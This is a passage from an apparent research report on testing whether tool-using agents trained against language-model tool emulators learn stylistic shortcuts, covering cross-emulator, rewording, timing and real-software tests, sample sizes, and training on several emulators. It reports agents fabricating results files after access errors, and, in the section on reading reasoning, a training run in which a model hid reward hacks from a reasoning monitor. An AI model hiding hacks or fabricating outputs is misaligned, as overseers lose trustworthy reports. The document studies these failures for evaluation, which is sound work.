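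The main LOGIGEN results have a similar weakness involving the simulated user. Zeng and colleagues' best agent scored 79.5 percent on τ²-Bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user, as it had in training. The 80 percent they list for GPT-5 came with GPT-4.1 as the user. The agent's score may be only slightly overstated, because it trained at temperature 1.0, which held up with GPT-4.1 in the smaller experiment.

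The second premise has good support for simulated users, but whether agents learn the same kind of shortcut from emulated tool faults remains untested. None of these studies trains an agent on emulated outages and then tests it on outages from another emulator or from real services. Even if performance dropped in such a test, that alone wouldn't show that the agent had learned a shortcut, because the new outages might be harder to recover from.

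## Testing whether an agent relies on the emulator's habits

A message-only baseline can show that an emulator's style predicts the right response, but an agent may have ignored that cue in training. To find out, a tester has to change the cue, keep the fault the same and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The tester can swap the emulator, reword the message, change when the fault occurs, or replace the emulator with real software. Nobody seems to have run all four tests on an agent trained on emulated faults, so the evidence comes from studies that ran parts of them on other agents.

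The tests work only if ordinary code keeps the tool's state and decides which calls fail, why and for how long, while the emulator just writes the message. If the emulator also decides whether a payment went through, swapping emulators changes the fault as well as the style. An attempt succeeds if the agent completes the task or, when the task can't be completed, correctly reports that. The tester should also record the agent's next action after each fault, because the agent can complete a task even after misdiagnosing a fault.

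### Swapping the emulator

The cross-emulator test needs two emulators, A and B, preferably from different model families:

1. Write a list of test faults, specifying the cause, the tool's state and the timing of each.
2. Train one agent with emulator A. Train a second agent with emulator B, using the same starting model, tasks and fault schedule.
3. Test both agents on the listed faults, once with A writing the messages and once with B.
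4. Check that A and B gave the same facts about each fault, and drop the faults where they didn't.

*S_AB* is the success rate of the agent trained on A when B writes the test messages. The simplest gap to measure is *S_AA − S_AB*, but a gap of 10 points could mean that the agent depends on A's habits or that B's messages are harder for any agent to use. The second agent's scores distinguish between these explanations, as two invented sets of results show.

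| Explanation | Agent | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is harder | Trained on A | 80 | 70 |
| B is harder | Trained on B | 80 | 70 |
| B is unfamiliar | Trained on A | 80 | 70 |
| B is unfamiliar | Trained on B | 70 | 80 |

The agent trained on A has the same scores in both cases. The familiarity gap averages the two directions:

*G = ½ [(S_AA − S_AB) + (S_BB − S_BA)]*

It is 0 in the first case and 10 points in the second. If B's messages lower every agent's score by the same number of points, *S_AB* and *S_BB* fall equally and the effect cancels out. Any general advantage of one agent over the other also cancels out. This doesn't hold near 0 or 100 percent, where scores can't fall or rise much further. LOGIGEN's test with simulated users covered only one direction, because no agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the user.

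A positive gap doesn't identify the cue, and part of it may come from something harmless, such as practice with A's error format. An agent can also rely on a cue without producing a gap. If both emulators write "temporarily unavailable" mainly for brief outages, an agent that relies on the phrase does equally well with both. Training results also vary from run to run, so the tester should train several agents on each emulator before attributing a gap to the emulator.

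### Rewording the fault

A restyling test can examine a specific cue, and it needs only one trained agent:

1. Run the agent until a fault occurs and save the conversation at that point.
2. Write several versions of the error with the same facts, for instance a terse line of program output and a polite paragraph.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test check that the facts match.
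4. Continue from the saved point with each version and compare what the agent does.

The style gap is the success rate with the emulator's wording minus the success rate with the new wording. The tester should also report how often the next action changed, because opposite changes cancel out in the gap. If new wording turns 15 of 100 right actions wrong and 15 wrong ones right, the gap is zero even though the agent changed its behaviour 30 times. Some changes are random, so the tester should run the original wording twice and count how often the action differs between the two runs.

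Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, used a similar design but varied how the error reached the agent instead of how it was worded. They wrote 60 scenarios with six read-only tools and gave each scenario three kinds of error. The agent was supposed to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the call after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. Each error appeared either in the tool's reply or in a note in the user's message, with or without a sentence of guidance on what to do next, which made 720 conversations per model. Their software always produced the same output from the same input, so random variation couldn't explain any difference.

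The table shows how often four of the models chose the right next action, in percent.

| Model | Error | Tool reply | Tool reply, guidance | Note | Note, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Temporary | 37 | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrecoverable | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Temporary | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrecoverable | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temporary | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
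| Llama-3.1-8B | Unrecoverable | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Temporary | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unrecoverable | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The note mostly replaced Qwen2.5-7B's habit of stopping with a habit of retrying. This helped with temporary errors, but without guidance the model also called the tool again after most unrecoverable ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of error fell slightly, from 68.5 to 65 percent. A test with only temporary errors would have shown only the improvement.

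Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no style gap because it kept calling the tool after nearly every error, whatever the error's form. A restyling test therefore has to include faults that require different actions.

These results don't isolate the effect of style, because the guidance adds information and both forms with a note also removed the failed call and its result from the conversation. Woo and colleagues separated some of these changes in a second study with 13 models, where the text of the note stayed the same. Pooled over models, accuracy without the failed exchange was 3.8 points lower for the smaller models and 1.9 points lower for the larger ones. Both differences fell within the five-point margin the team had chosen in advance for calling the forms equivalent. But an average over several agents can hide a reversal in one of them. Llama-3.1-8B stopped after 98 percent of unrecoverable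 errors when the exchange remained and after none when it was removed.

Woo and colleagues didn't train any of these models, so agents can be sensitive to the form of an error before any training on an emulator. A tester should run the starting model through the same test and subtract its style gap from the trained model's. If the gap is 9 points before training and 12 afterwards, training on the emulator accounts for only 3 points. The change should also match the cue that was rewarded in training.

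### Error wording on a successful call

The mirror version of this test reports a successful call in the emulator's error style. For example, the booking agent's payment call might return "Unfortunately this took a little longer than usual, but your payment has gone through and your room is booked." Every statement in the message must be true, because an agent that reads a false report of failure is right to investigate. The agent should move on after reading the message, but it may pay again if it reacts to the tone. The mirror gap is the success rate with an ordinary receipt minus the success rate with the restyled one.

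The tester needs the ordinary receipts because agents sometimes report problems when nothing is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measures how often this happens. In its experiment, six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks while code inserted timeouts, missing tools, renamed parameters or silently corrupted values. Another model read the call, the tool's reply and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. It was not told whether there was a fault. Its judgments agreed with a human's on 85.9 percent of the 92 trials that both labelled.

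Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with a loud fault, 58.8 percent of trials with a silent fault, and 26.8 percent of trials in which the call had succeeded. If agents raise false alarms equally often whether or not there is a fault, the first two figures overstate detection, and agents detect about 44 percent of silent faults ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)) and 88 percent of loud ones.

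The baseline matters even more when comparing an agent before and after training. Suppose an agent reports 59 percent of silent faults before training and 75 percent after, but its false alarm rate also rises from 27 to 50 percent. The gap between the two rates falls from 32 to 25 percentage points, so the agent has become more suspicious without getting better at telling good replies from bad ones. Training could easily have this effect if the emulator's receipts look artificial.

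Success rates alone can miss such changes. After a silent corruption, the final stored data matched that of a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, only slightly less often than two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other (63.3 percent). This comparison doesn't capture cases where an agent reads a wrong value and passes it on to the user without changing any stored data. The experiment also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups' recovery rates didn't differ detectably.

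### Moving the fault in time

To test whether an agent relies on the timing of faults in training, the tester keeps the messages the same and changes when faults start and how long they last. For example, if every training fault started on the first call and cleared on the second, the test could include faults that start on the fourth call, last for five calls, or never clear. The timing gap is the agent's success rate with the training timing minus its success rate with the new timing.

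Longer outages are harder for any agent, so the starting model should again take the same test. The tester can record how often each agent retries after one, two, three and more errors in a row. If training never included more than two random faults in a row, and the trained agent abruptly stops retrying after the third error while the starting model doesn't, the trained agent has probably learned the limit. A gradual decline would be harder to interpret, since it is also sensible to retry less when a tool keeps failing.

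Moving a fault can change whether it takes effect, as well as when. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, missing tools and renamed parameters took effect only when the agent called a particular tool. In more than a quarter of the trials with these faults, that never happened, which is the main reason only 1,694 of the 1,920 trials entered the analysis. When these faults did take effect, the median step was the fifth, compared with the second for timeouts and corrupted values. The fairest comparison between loud and silent faults is therefore between timeouts, which agents noticed 91.6 percent of the time, and corrupted values, which they noticed 58.8 percent of the time.

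A later fault also leaves the agent fewer tool calls in which to recover. The same experiment limited every trial to 15 tool calls, and 27 percent of trials reached that limit. A tester who changes when faults occur should allow the same number of calls after each fault and report how many planned faults never occurred.

### Errors from real software

Different emulators may share habits, and a person's rewording may not read like real software errors. The final check therefore uses faults that no language model wrote. The tester can switch off a test copy of a payment service, or run a small program that fails on purpose and returns the error its software library produces. The reality gap is the agent's success rate on emulated faults minus its success rate on real faults with the same cause, state and timing.

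Comparing the trained agent with the starting model helps here too. Suppose the starting model succeeds on 40 percent of emulated faults and 35 percent of real ones, and training raises these figures to 80 and 50 percent. Training added 40 points with the emulator but only 15 with real software, so most of the improvement didn't carry over. The amount that carries over is the most relevant figure for deployment, but it doesn't show why the rest was lost. To find out, the tester can rewrite the real errors in the emulator's style without adding facts. If the agent then succeeds, it was relying on the style.

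Woo and colleagues ran a small test with errors from real software. They gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service. In one condition, the service refused every request with a 403 error, and the agent saw the message that Python's standard library prints. The agent reported the problem in 67 percent of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50 percent with Qwen3-32B. In 33 and 50 percent of runs, respectively, it wrote a results file, which it must have made up because it never received any data. These rates are rough because each model had only six runs, so a single run changes a rate by 17 percentage points.

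The same team also showed that rules based on error wording can work poorly on new errors. They wrote software that sorts errors by their text and adds guidance for each type. They based its rules on the standard error messages of common programming languages, libraries and protocols, and finalized them before looking at ToolMaze. On ToolMaze's 1,176 loud errors, the software added the right guidance in 29.8 percent of cases, the wrong guidance in 3.9 percent and none in the rest. These rules were handwritten, not learned by an agent. However, the software could add nothing when no rule matched, while an agent always has to do something next.

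### How many trials a gap needs

A small test can easily miss a gap or produce one by chance. To tell success rates *p₁* and *p₂* apart, each arm of the test needs about

*n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²*

independent trials, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The constants give a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 80 against 70 percent, *n* is about 293. For 80 against 75 percent, it is about 1,094. The cross-emulator test needs around 147 trials in each of its four cells to detect a familiarity gap of 10 points, which comes to about the same total as two arms of 293.

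Repeated trials on the same task are not independent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* has 374 trials with silent faults, but they come from only 24 tasks. The 95 percent interval around the 58.8 percent noticing rate runs from 45.7 to 71.2 percent after accounting for this repetition. If the trials were independent, it would run from about 54 to 64 percent. Roughly 57 independent trials would give the wider interval, so a tester gains more from adding tasks than from repeating them.

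A restyling test can use fewer trials because it compares two versions of the same saved conversation, so differences between tasks largely cancel out. But the saved conversations have to be varied. Woo and colleagues tested 90 errors from real coding sessions and found that one larger model chose correctly 57.8 percent of the time when the failed exchange remained and 45.6 percent when it was removed (p = 0.027). The 90 errors came from only six sessions, and leaving out one session could raise the p-value to 0.077.

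### What a fault test can support

Suppose the payment tool returns a false receipt and the agent tells the user that the room is booked. The agent may have ignored evidence that the receipt was false, or it may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 1,191 runs of customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, with five agents and four kinds of silent fault. For each run, it recorded whether the agent acted on the false information and whether the agent had seen evidence to the contrary before it first used that information.

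In one of the four faults, an airline tool confirms a change to a reservation but doesn't make it. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation. In the main analysis, agents acted on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. They never saw the unchanged reservation in 57 of these runs, first saw it after relying on the confirmation in 27, and saw it before relying on the confirmation in 17. All 101 runs support the claim that false confirmations mislead agents, but only the last 17 can support the claim that agents relied on a confirmation despite evidence against it.

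The same distinction applies to style shortcuts. To claim that an agent followed the wording instead of checking the status page, a tester should count only runs in which the page was available and would have shown the true state. To claim that the agent disregarded the page, the tester should count only runs in which the agent opened it before acting. He and colleagues recommend stating the number of qualifying runs next to each claim.

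Small cues in the tool's interface can change these numbers. In a paired check, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again. Agents then looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and all 18 lookups came too late. They acted on the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76. An emulator whose receipts happen to include such a cue could therefore make an agent look more careful than it is, and a cross-emulator test would be misleading if only one of the two emulators included it.

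Automated judges are another source of error. He and colleagues had reviewers label 120 faulty runs and compared several automated methods with the labels. A language model given a description of the fault identified runs in which the agent relied on it with an F1 score of 0.82. But it also flagged 16 of 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, compared with 5 of 32 runs without a fault, so it was apparently detecting the fault more than the agent's reliance on it. The judge found the exact step where reliance began only 49 percent of the time. Testers who use such a judge should check it against human labels on runs where the agent handled the fault well.

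### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can suggest which cues to test. For example, if the agent writes that the outage is probably brief because the service apologised, the tester can remove the apology and see whether the agent still retries. The tester can infer much less from reasoning that omits a cue, because an agent can use a cue without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a measurement of this problem, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model used but failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, while hacking-associated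 features became 26 percent more common in its solutions. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for such terms would have shown hacking in decline.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The result concerns reward hacking, not tool faults, and most trainers of tool-using agents may never penalise reasoning in this way. Still, the model left some hacks unmentioned from the start. A habit such as retrying after a polite message may be even less likely to appear in the reasoning, because the agent doesn't need to work it out in words.

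A tester can use the restyling test to estimate how often an agent relies on style without mentioning it in its reasoning. The tester takes the cases where new wording changed the agent's action and counts how many times the agent mentioned the wording in its original reasoning. If it did so in only 20 percent of these cases, a search of its reasoning would miss about 80 percent of the cases where it relied on style.

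## Training against several emulator models

An agent that trains with a single emulator can earn reward by relying on any pattern in that emulator's faults that predicts the right response. A trainer could instead divide the faults among several emulator models, so that a rule based on one model's patterns fails with the others. Roboticists have used a similar method, called domain randomization, for about a decade. They train a policy across many variations of a simulator so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

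### Randomized simulators in robotics

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used the method to train a network that locates objects on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, the simulator randomized the textures of the table, floor and robot, the lights, the camera position and the clutter. The network trained only on synthetic images but located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, according to He and Xu's survey of the field, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026).

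The method relies on two assumptions. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) assumes that the relevant and irrelevant properties of a scene vary independently, and that the right answer depends only on the relevant ones. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the other, that the real world lies within the range of variations.

Training against several emulators varies the style of tool faults, but each emulator's style can still depend on the cause of the fault. A robot simulator picks a table's texture without regard to where the object is, whereas an emulator may choose its words after reading what is wrong with the tool. The emulators' styles may also not cover those of real error messages. For example, none of four emulators might ever write anything as terse as "payment declined".

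Variation can't replace accuracy either. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which varying the simulated physics wasn't enough. Its developers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors and then randomized only what remained uncertain. Similarly, if an emulated payment tool never takes the money before it times out, rewording its timeout messages won't prepare an agent for a real service that does.

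### A learned simulator with adjustable noise

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed how an agent can exploit a simulator that is itself a neural network. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game Doom. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a network to predict what happens next, and then trained the agent entirely inside those predictions. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

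They then changed the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are, and trained an agent at each setting. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100. An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | In the simulator | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
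| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the agent scored almost perfectly without learning to dodge. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made them harder to predict. Scores in the simulator fell steadily as it rose, while scores in the real game peaked at 1.15. The agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with a simulated customer at temperature 1.0 similarly earned less in training but held up better with a different model.

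The comparison with tool faults is limited because the noise in Doom restored an event that the simulator had left out, whereas a higher temperature in a tool emulator mostly changes the wording. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) later applied domain randomization to learned simulators, training on many versions of the simulator in the hope that a policy able to handle all of them would also handle the true environment.

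### What a trainer can vary

A trainer can vary an emulator's temperature, its prompt or the underlying model. Each choice leaves some artifacts untouched.

| What varies | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How often the emulator departs from its likeliest words | Favourite phrases, format, any information about the cause in the prompt |
| Prompt or persona | Tone, length, layout | The model's own habits, any information about the cause in the prompt |
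| Underlying model | The fingerprint | Habits that models share, the prompt, the fault schedule |

Temperature changes the odds between possible words. If the odds are 19 to 1 at temperature 1, they become 19^(1/*T*) to 1 at temperature *T*. Suppose the booking agent's emulator chooses between two openings, and at temperature 1 it picks "temporarily unavailable" for 95 percent of transient faults and 5 percent of permanent ones. The phrase would identify the kind of fault 99.7 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 81 percent of the time at temperature 2. The trainer would have to raise the temperature above about 1.34 to make the phrase less reliable than the status page, which is right 90 percent of the time.

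In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times at temperature 1.0. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Even at temperature 2, with a filter to remove very unlikely words, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. They also note that such high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

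Different personas help more, at least for simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chat assistants with several simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and compared each assistant with the untrained one on requests from real users. An assistant trained with a plain role-playing user won 55.4 percent of the comparisons, and one trained with randomly drawn personas, such as an impatient user, won 61.3 percent. Tuning the simulated user on real conversations raised this to 68.4 percent, so personas provided only part of the benefit of realistic behaviour. A role-playing model with 32 billion parameters brought no clear gain over the smaller one.

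Of these options, only changing the underlying model replaces the stylistic fingerprint. But every emulator can still reveal information about the fault from its prompt, and using more models to write the messages doesn't change the fault schedule.

### When several emulators defeat the shortcut

Suppose *K* emulators each write an equal share of the payment tool's faults, and half of the faults are transient. One agent relies on the wording of the faults, and another relies on the status page and is right 90 percent of the time. Which agent earns more reward depends on how the emulators' cues relate to each other.

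**Only one emulator has the cue.** One emulator uses "temporarily unavailable" as before, and the others use it equally often for both kinds of fault. An agent that always follows the phrase is right 95 percent of the time with the first emulator and half the time with the rest, which gives an average of

*(0.95 + 0.5(K − 1)) / K*

This comes to 72.5 percent for two emulators and 61.3 percent for four. Adding a single emulator was enough to make checking the status page earn more.

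However, the other emulators do little to discourage the shortcut unless they use the same phrase without the same meaning. If the second emulator never writes the phrase, it appears only where it is reliable. An agent that retries when it sees the phrase, and otherwise checks the status page, is then right about 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than one that always checks. If the second emulator uses the phrase for 30 percent of both kinds of fault, as the real services in this example do, the same agent is right only about 85 percent of the time. The two agents are equally accurate when the second emulator uses the phrase for 6.25 percent of both kinds of fault.

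**Each emulator has its own cue.** One emulator might apologise for brief outages, while another describes them at greater length. An agent that recognises the emulator can apply the matching rule. Suppose it recognises the emulator 97 percent of the time, about as often as Sun and colleagues' classifier recognised the author of a full-length answer, and guesses otherwise. It is then right in

*0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 93.7 percent*

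of cases, whatever the number of emulators, so the shortcut still earns more than the status page. Recognition has to fall below about 89 percent before the status page wins. If the emulators' cues contradict each other, so that a misidentified emulator leads to the wrong rule instead of a guess, the threshold rises to about 94 percent.

One short error message may not reliably reveal which emulator wrote it, but an agent can combine evidence from several replies. If it can tell two emulators apart 75 percent of the time from one reply, a majority vote over five replies is right about 90 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. A trainer can prevent this by drawing a new emulator for every reply. With 75 percent recognition, the shortcut would earn only about 84 percent. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* treats how often the emulator changes as a setting to tune. If it changes often,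 ordinary code must keep the tool's state, or one emulator might contradict what another just reported.

Robots can learn this kind of shortcut too. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and task. When they gave the arm one task from the other task's camera position, it ignored the instruction and performed the task it had learned from that position. Its success rate on these mismatched combinations was 20 percent. Adding demonstrations of a third task from both positions raised the rate to 75 percent and eliminated the confusion between tasks.

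More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations fell to zero, because every position now identified a task.

It is a mistake to have one emulator write all the payment faults and another all the search faults, or to give them different mixtures of faults. If 80 percent of one emulator's faults are transient and 80 percent of the other's are permanent, an agent that recognises the emulator by its style can guess the kind of fault correctly 80 percent of the time without using the content of the message. Each emulator should therefore write every kind of fault for every tool, in the same proportions.

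**All emulators share the cue.** If every emulator uses "temporarily unavailable" in the same way, following the phrase is right 95 percent of the time for any *K*, so using several emulators does not help.

| Emulators' cues | Shortcut, 2 emulators | Shortcut, 4 emulators | Status page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one has the cue | 72.5 | 61.3 | 90 |
| Each has its own, 97 percent recognition | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90 |
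| All share the cue | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The number of emulators matters less than whether their cues conflict and whether the agent can tell the emulators apart. Eight emulators that share a cue phrase are no better than one. If a ninth emulator uses the phrase at random, an agent that always follows the phrase is right exactly 90 percent of the time. More than one-ninth of the faults must therefore come from emulators like the ninth before the agent earns more reward by checking the status page than by following the phrase.

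Before training an agent, a trainer can find out which case applies by running the message-only baseline across emulators. If the cue is specific to one emulator, a second classifier that predicts the emulator from the message shows whether an agent could tell the emulators apart.

### How alike language models are

Nobody seems to have made this comparison for emulated errors. Research on other kinds of text suggests that shared cues are a serious possibility.

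Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different models. Average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and models from different companies sometimes wrote the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures overstate the problem, because two answers to the same request will resemble each other through their shared topic and format. When they looked only at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

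Their own data still show a shared habit. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so this isn't typical. But an error message leaves less room for invention than a metaphor, and phrases such as "temporarily unavailable" could be just as common among emulators.

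Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was only 2.2 points higher when the models came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A trainer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

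*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a modest benefit from mixing model families. It used simple classifiers to predict whether a statement was true from the internal activations of 15 models. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they were from the same family and 0.26 when they were not.

These results concern models answering questions, but *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that different models can share a bias as simulators. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 percent of customer-service tasks when the users were real people, and between 82.4 and 84.4 percent when three leading commercial models simulated the users. All three made the tasks too easy, and by nearly the same amount. An agent trained with a mixture of them would still encounter unrealistically helpful customers.

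Tool emulators may share a bias for the same reason, since developers train them to be helpful assistants. This is an inference, because similar wording creates a shared shortcut only if the models also use it for the same kind of fault.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have varied which model writes the emulated tool faults during training. The closest experiments vary the agent's inputs or replace one simulated user with another.

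*AgentRobustBench* applies domain randomization to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO to call tools. It replaces the roughly 4,000 clean examples in an existing recipe with altered versions, in which requests contain typos, several tools have the same name, or descriptions are misleading. None of the examples contain runtime errors such as timeouts.

The team then tested both agents on 199 tasks, running each task once with each of six kinds of runtime error, for 1,194 trials per agent. The agent trained on clean examples failed 808 times, and the agent trained on varied examples failed 702 times. The errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for the first agent and 23.1 points for the second, so the varied training reduced the drop by about 27 percent without including any such errors.

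Much of this improvement came from avoiding the harm done by ordinary training on clean examples. The starting model succeeded in about 37 percent of trials with runtime errors. Training it on clean examples lowered this to 32 percent, while using varied examples instead raised it to 41 percent.

The team attributes the gain to more persistent retrying. The agent trained on clean examples gave up without another call in 380 of its failures, compared with about 240 for the agent trained on varied examples. Successes rose by 106, and wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

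In this benchmark, every error affects only the first call, even refused logins and messages that a parameter is no longer valid. The agent gets full credit for a correct retry and none for stopping, so it could do well by repeating its call after any error, without working out what went wrong. The extra wrong calls are also a concern because many of them repeat a call with slightly changed arguments, which in a payment could mean the wrong amount. The result shows that varied training can change behaviour on errors the agent has never seen. To show that the agent had learned to recover, the test would also need faults for which retrying is wrong.

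In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent in one text environment and tested it in others. In half of the attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a monitor in a household task. The table shows the average success rate in three unseen environments for agents that had first learned from example solutions.

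| Training environment | Original text (%) | With irrelevant details (%) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 16.8 | 17.9 | 7.0 |
| Online shopping | 13.3 | 17.7 | 33.4 |
| Box-pushing puzzle | 22.3 | 23.6 | 5.7 |

Only the gain for online shopping was large. With the added details, most scores in unseen environments were still lower than before reinforcement learning, so the method mainly reduced forgetting. Liu and colleagues also found that too much irrelevant text made the training tasks hard to learn.

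The text this method adds has no connection to the right action, a condition that several emulators may not meet. But the method leaves the original text in place. If an error still contains "temporarily unavailable", an agent can learn to find that phrase among the irrelevant details and rely on it as before.

Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and another with MIMESIS-9B, a small model they had tuned on human conversations. They had also trained MIMESIS-9B to show 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, including changing its requirements and refusing to clarify a request. They then tested both agents with nine user models that neither had encountered in training. Across eight environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS-9B scored 29.54 on average and the other 26.10. The MIMESIS-9B agent did better with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. A further version,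 which also learned from coaching notes based on the simulated user's private reasoning, scored 31.09.

Each agent trained with only one simulator, so the experiment doesn't test the benefit of using several, but it does show that training with a better simulator can improve an agent's results with unfamiliar ones. The 13 behaviours also provide variation within one model, and were chosen because real users behave that way. The equivalent for tools would be one emulator that reproduces the range of messages found in real software, which might help more than four emulators that all write like assistants.

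### What several emulators cost

Using several emulators needn't increase the number of emulated replies. If one of four models writes each reply, the price per reply is the average of the four prices. Memory is a bigger concern for a trainer who runs open models, because all four must stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter emulator takes about 64 gigabytes, so four take 256. Four emulators the size of GTM, the 1.5-billion-parameter model by Ren and colleagues, would take only 12. But if all four were trained on examples from the same model, they would probably have the same habits, and the trainer would get less variety.

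Each additional emulator also needs checking, because models can report errors that don't exist, as some did in *EnvSimBench*. An emulator's distinctive mistakes make it easier to recognise. A trainer who reviews 200 faults from each emulator would have to review 800 for four emulators.

Using several emulators can also make the reward noisier. If one emulator's messages are more helpful, GRPO will reinforce the attempts that happened to get that emulator, whatever the agent did. The trainer can avoid this by using the same sequence of emulators for every attempt in a group and changing the sequence between groups.

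### Keeping one emulator for testing

A developer with five emulators should train the agent with four and keep the fifth for testing. In *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, the same Qwen model simulates the tools in both training and evaluation, so the results don't measure how well the agent would handle tool replies from a different source.

Suh and colleagues tested assistants with both held-out simulators and real people. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the user model tuned on real conversations, while the assistant trained with the tuned model also did well with role-playing users. A study with 283 participants produced a similar result. The assistant trained with a plain role-playing user won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the tuned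 model won 58.1 percent. The held-out simulator was therefore a useful guide to performance with people, though this is one study and it concerns conversation.

The held-out emulator should differ from the others in more than its brand. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. A trainer should compare the emulators' error messages before choosing one to hold out. The held-out emulator must also play no part in training decisions. If the trainer saves ten versions of the agent and keeps the one that scores best with the held-out emulator, that score will be too high.

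To measure the benefit of using several emulators, the trainer needs to compare agents trained on the same total number of faults. For instance, one agent could train on 10,000 faults from a single emulator and another on 2,500 from each of four, with the same causes and timing in both sets. Repeating the single-emulator run with each of the four models would show whether any benefit comes from the mixture or from one good emulator.

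Success with the fifth emulator would show that the agent doesn't depend on patterns found only in the other four. The trainer still needs the test with errors from real software to rule out a cue that all five share.

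## Removing the cue from the faults themselves

Adding emulators doesn't help if they all describe brief outages in the same way. A trainer can instead change the faults so that their wording no longer reveals whether they are transient, which works even with a single emulator. Making each message look more realistic, as critique refinement does, isn't enough, because a realistic phrase can still appear mostly in transient faults. Four other methods target the cue more directly, but each leaves some artifacts.

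| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Known phrases that predict the right response | Unknown cues, combinations of phrases |
| Common authorship | Signs that a model wrote only the failures | Wording that differs between causes |
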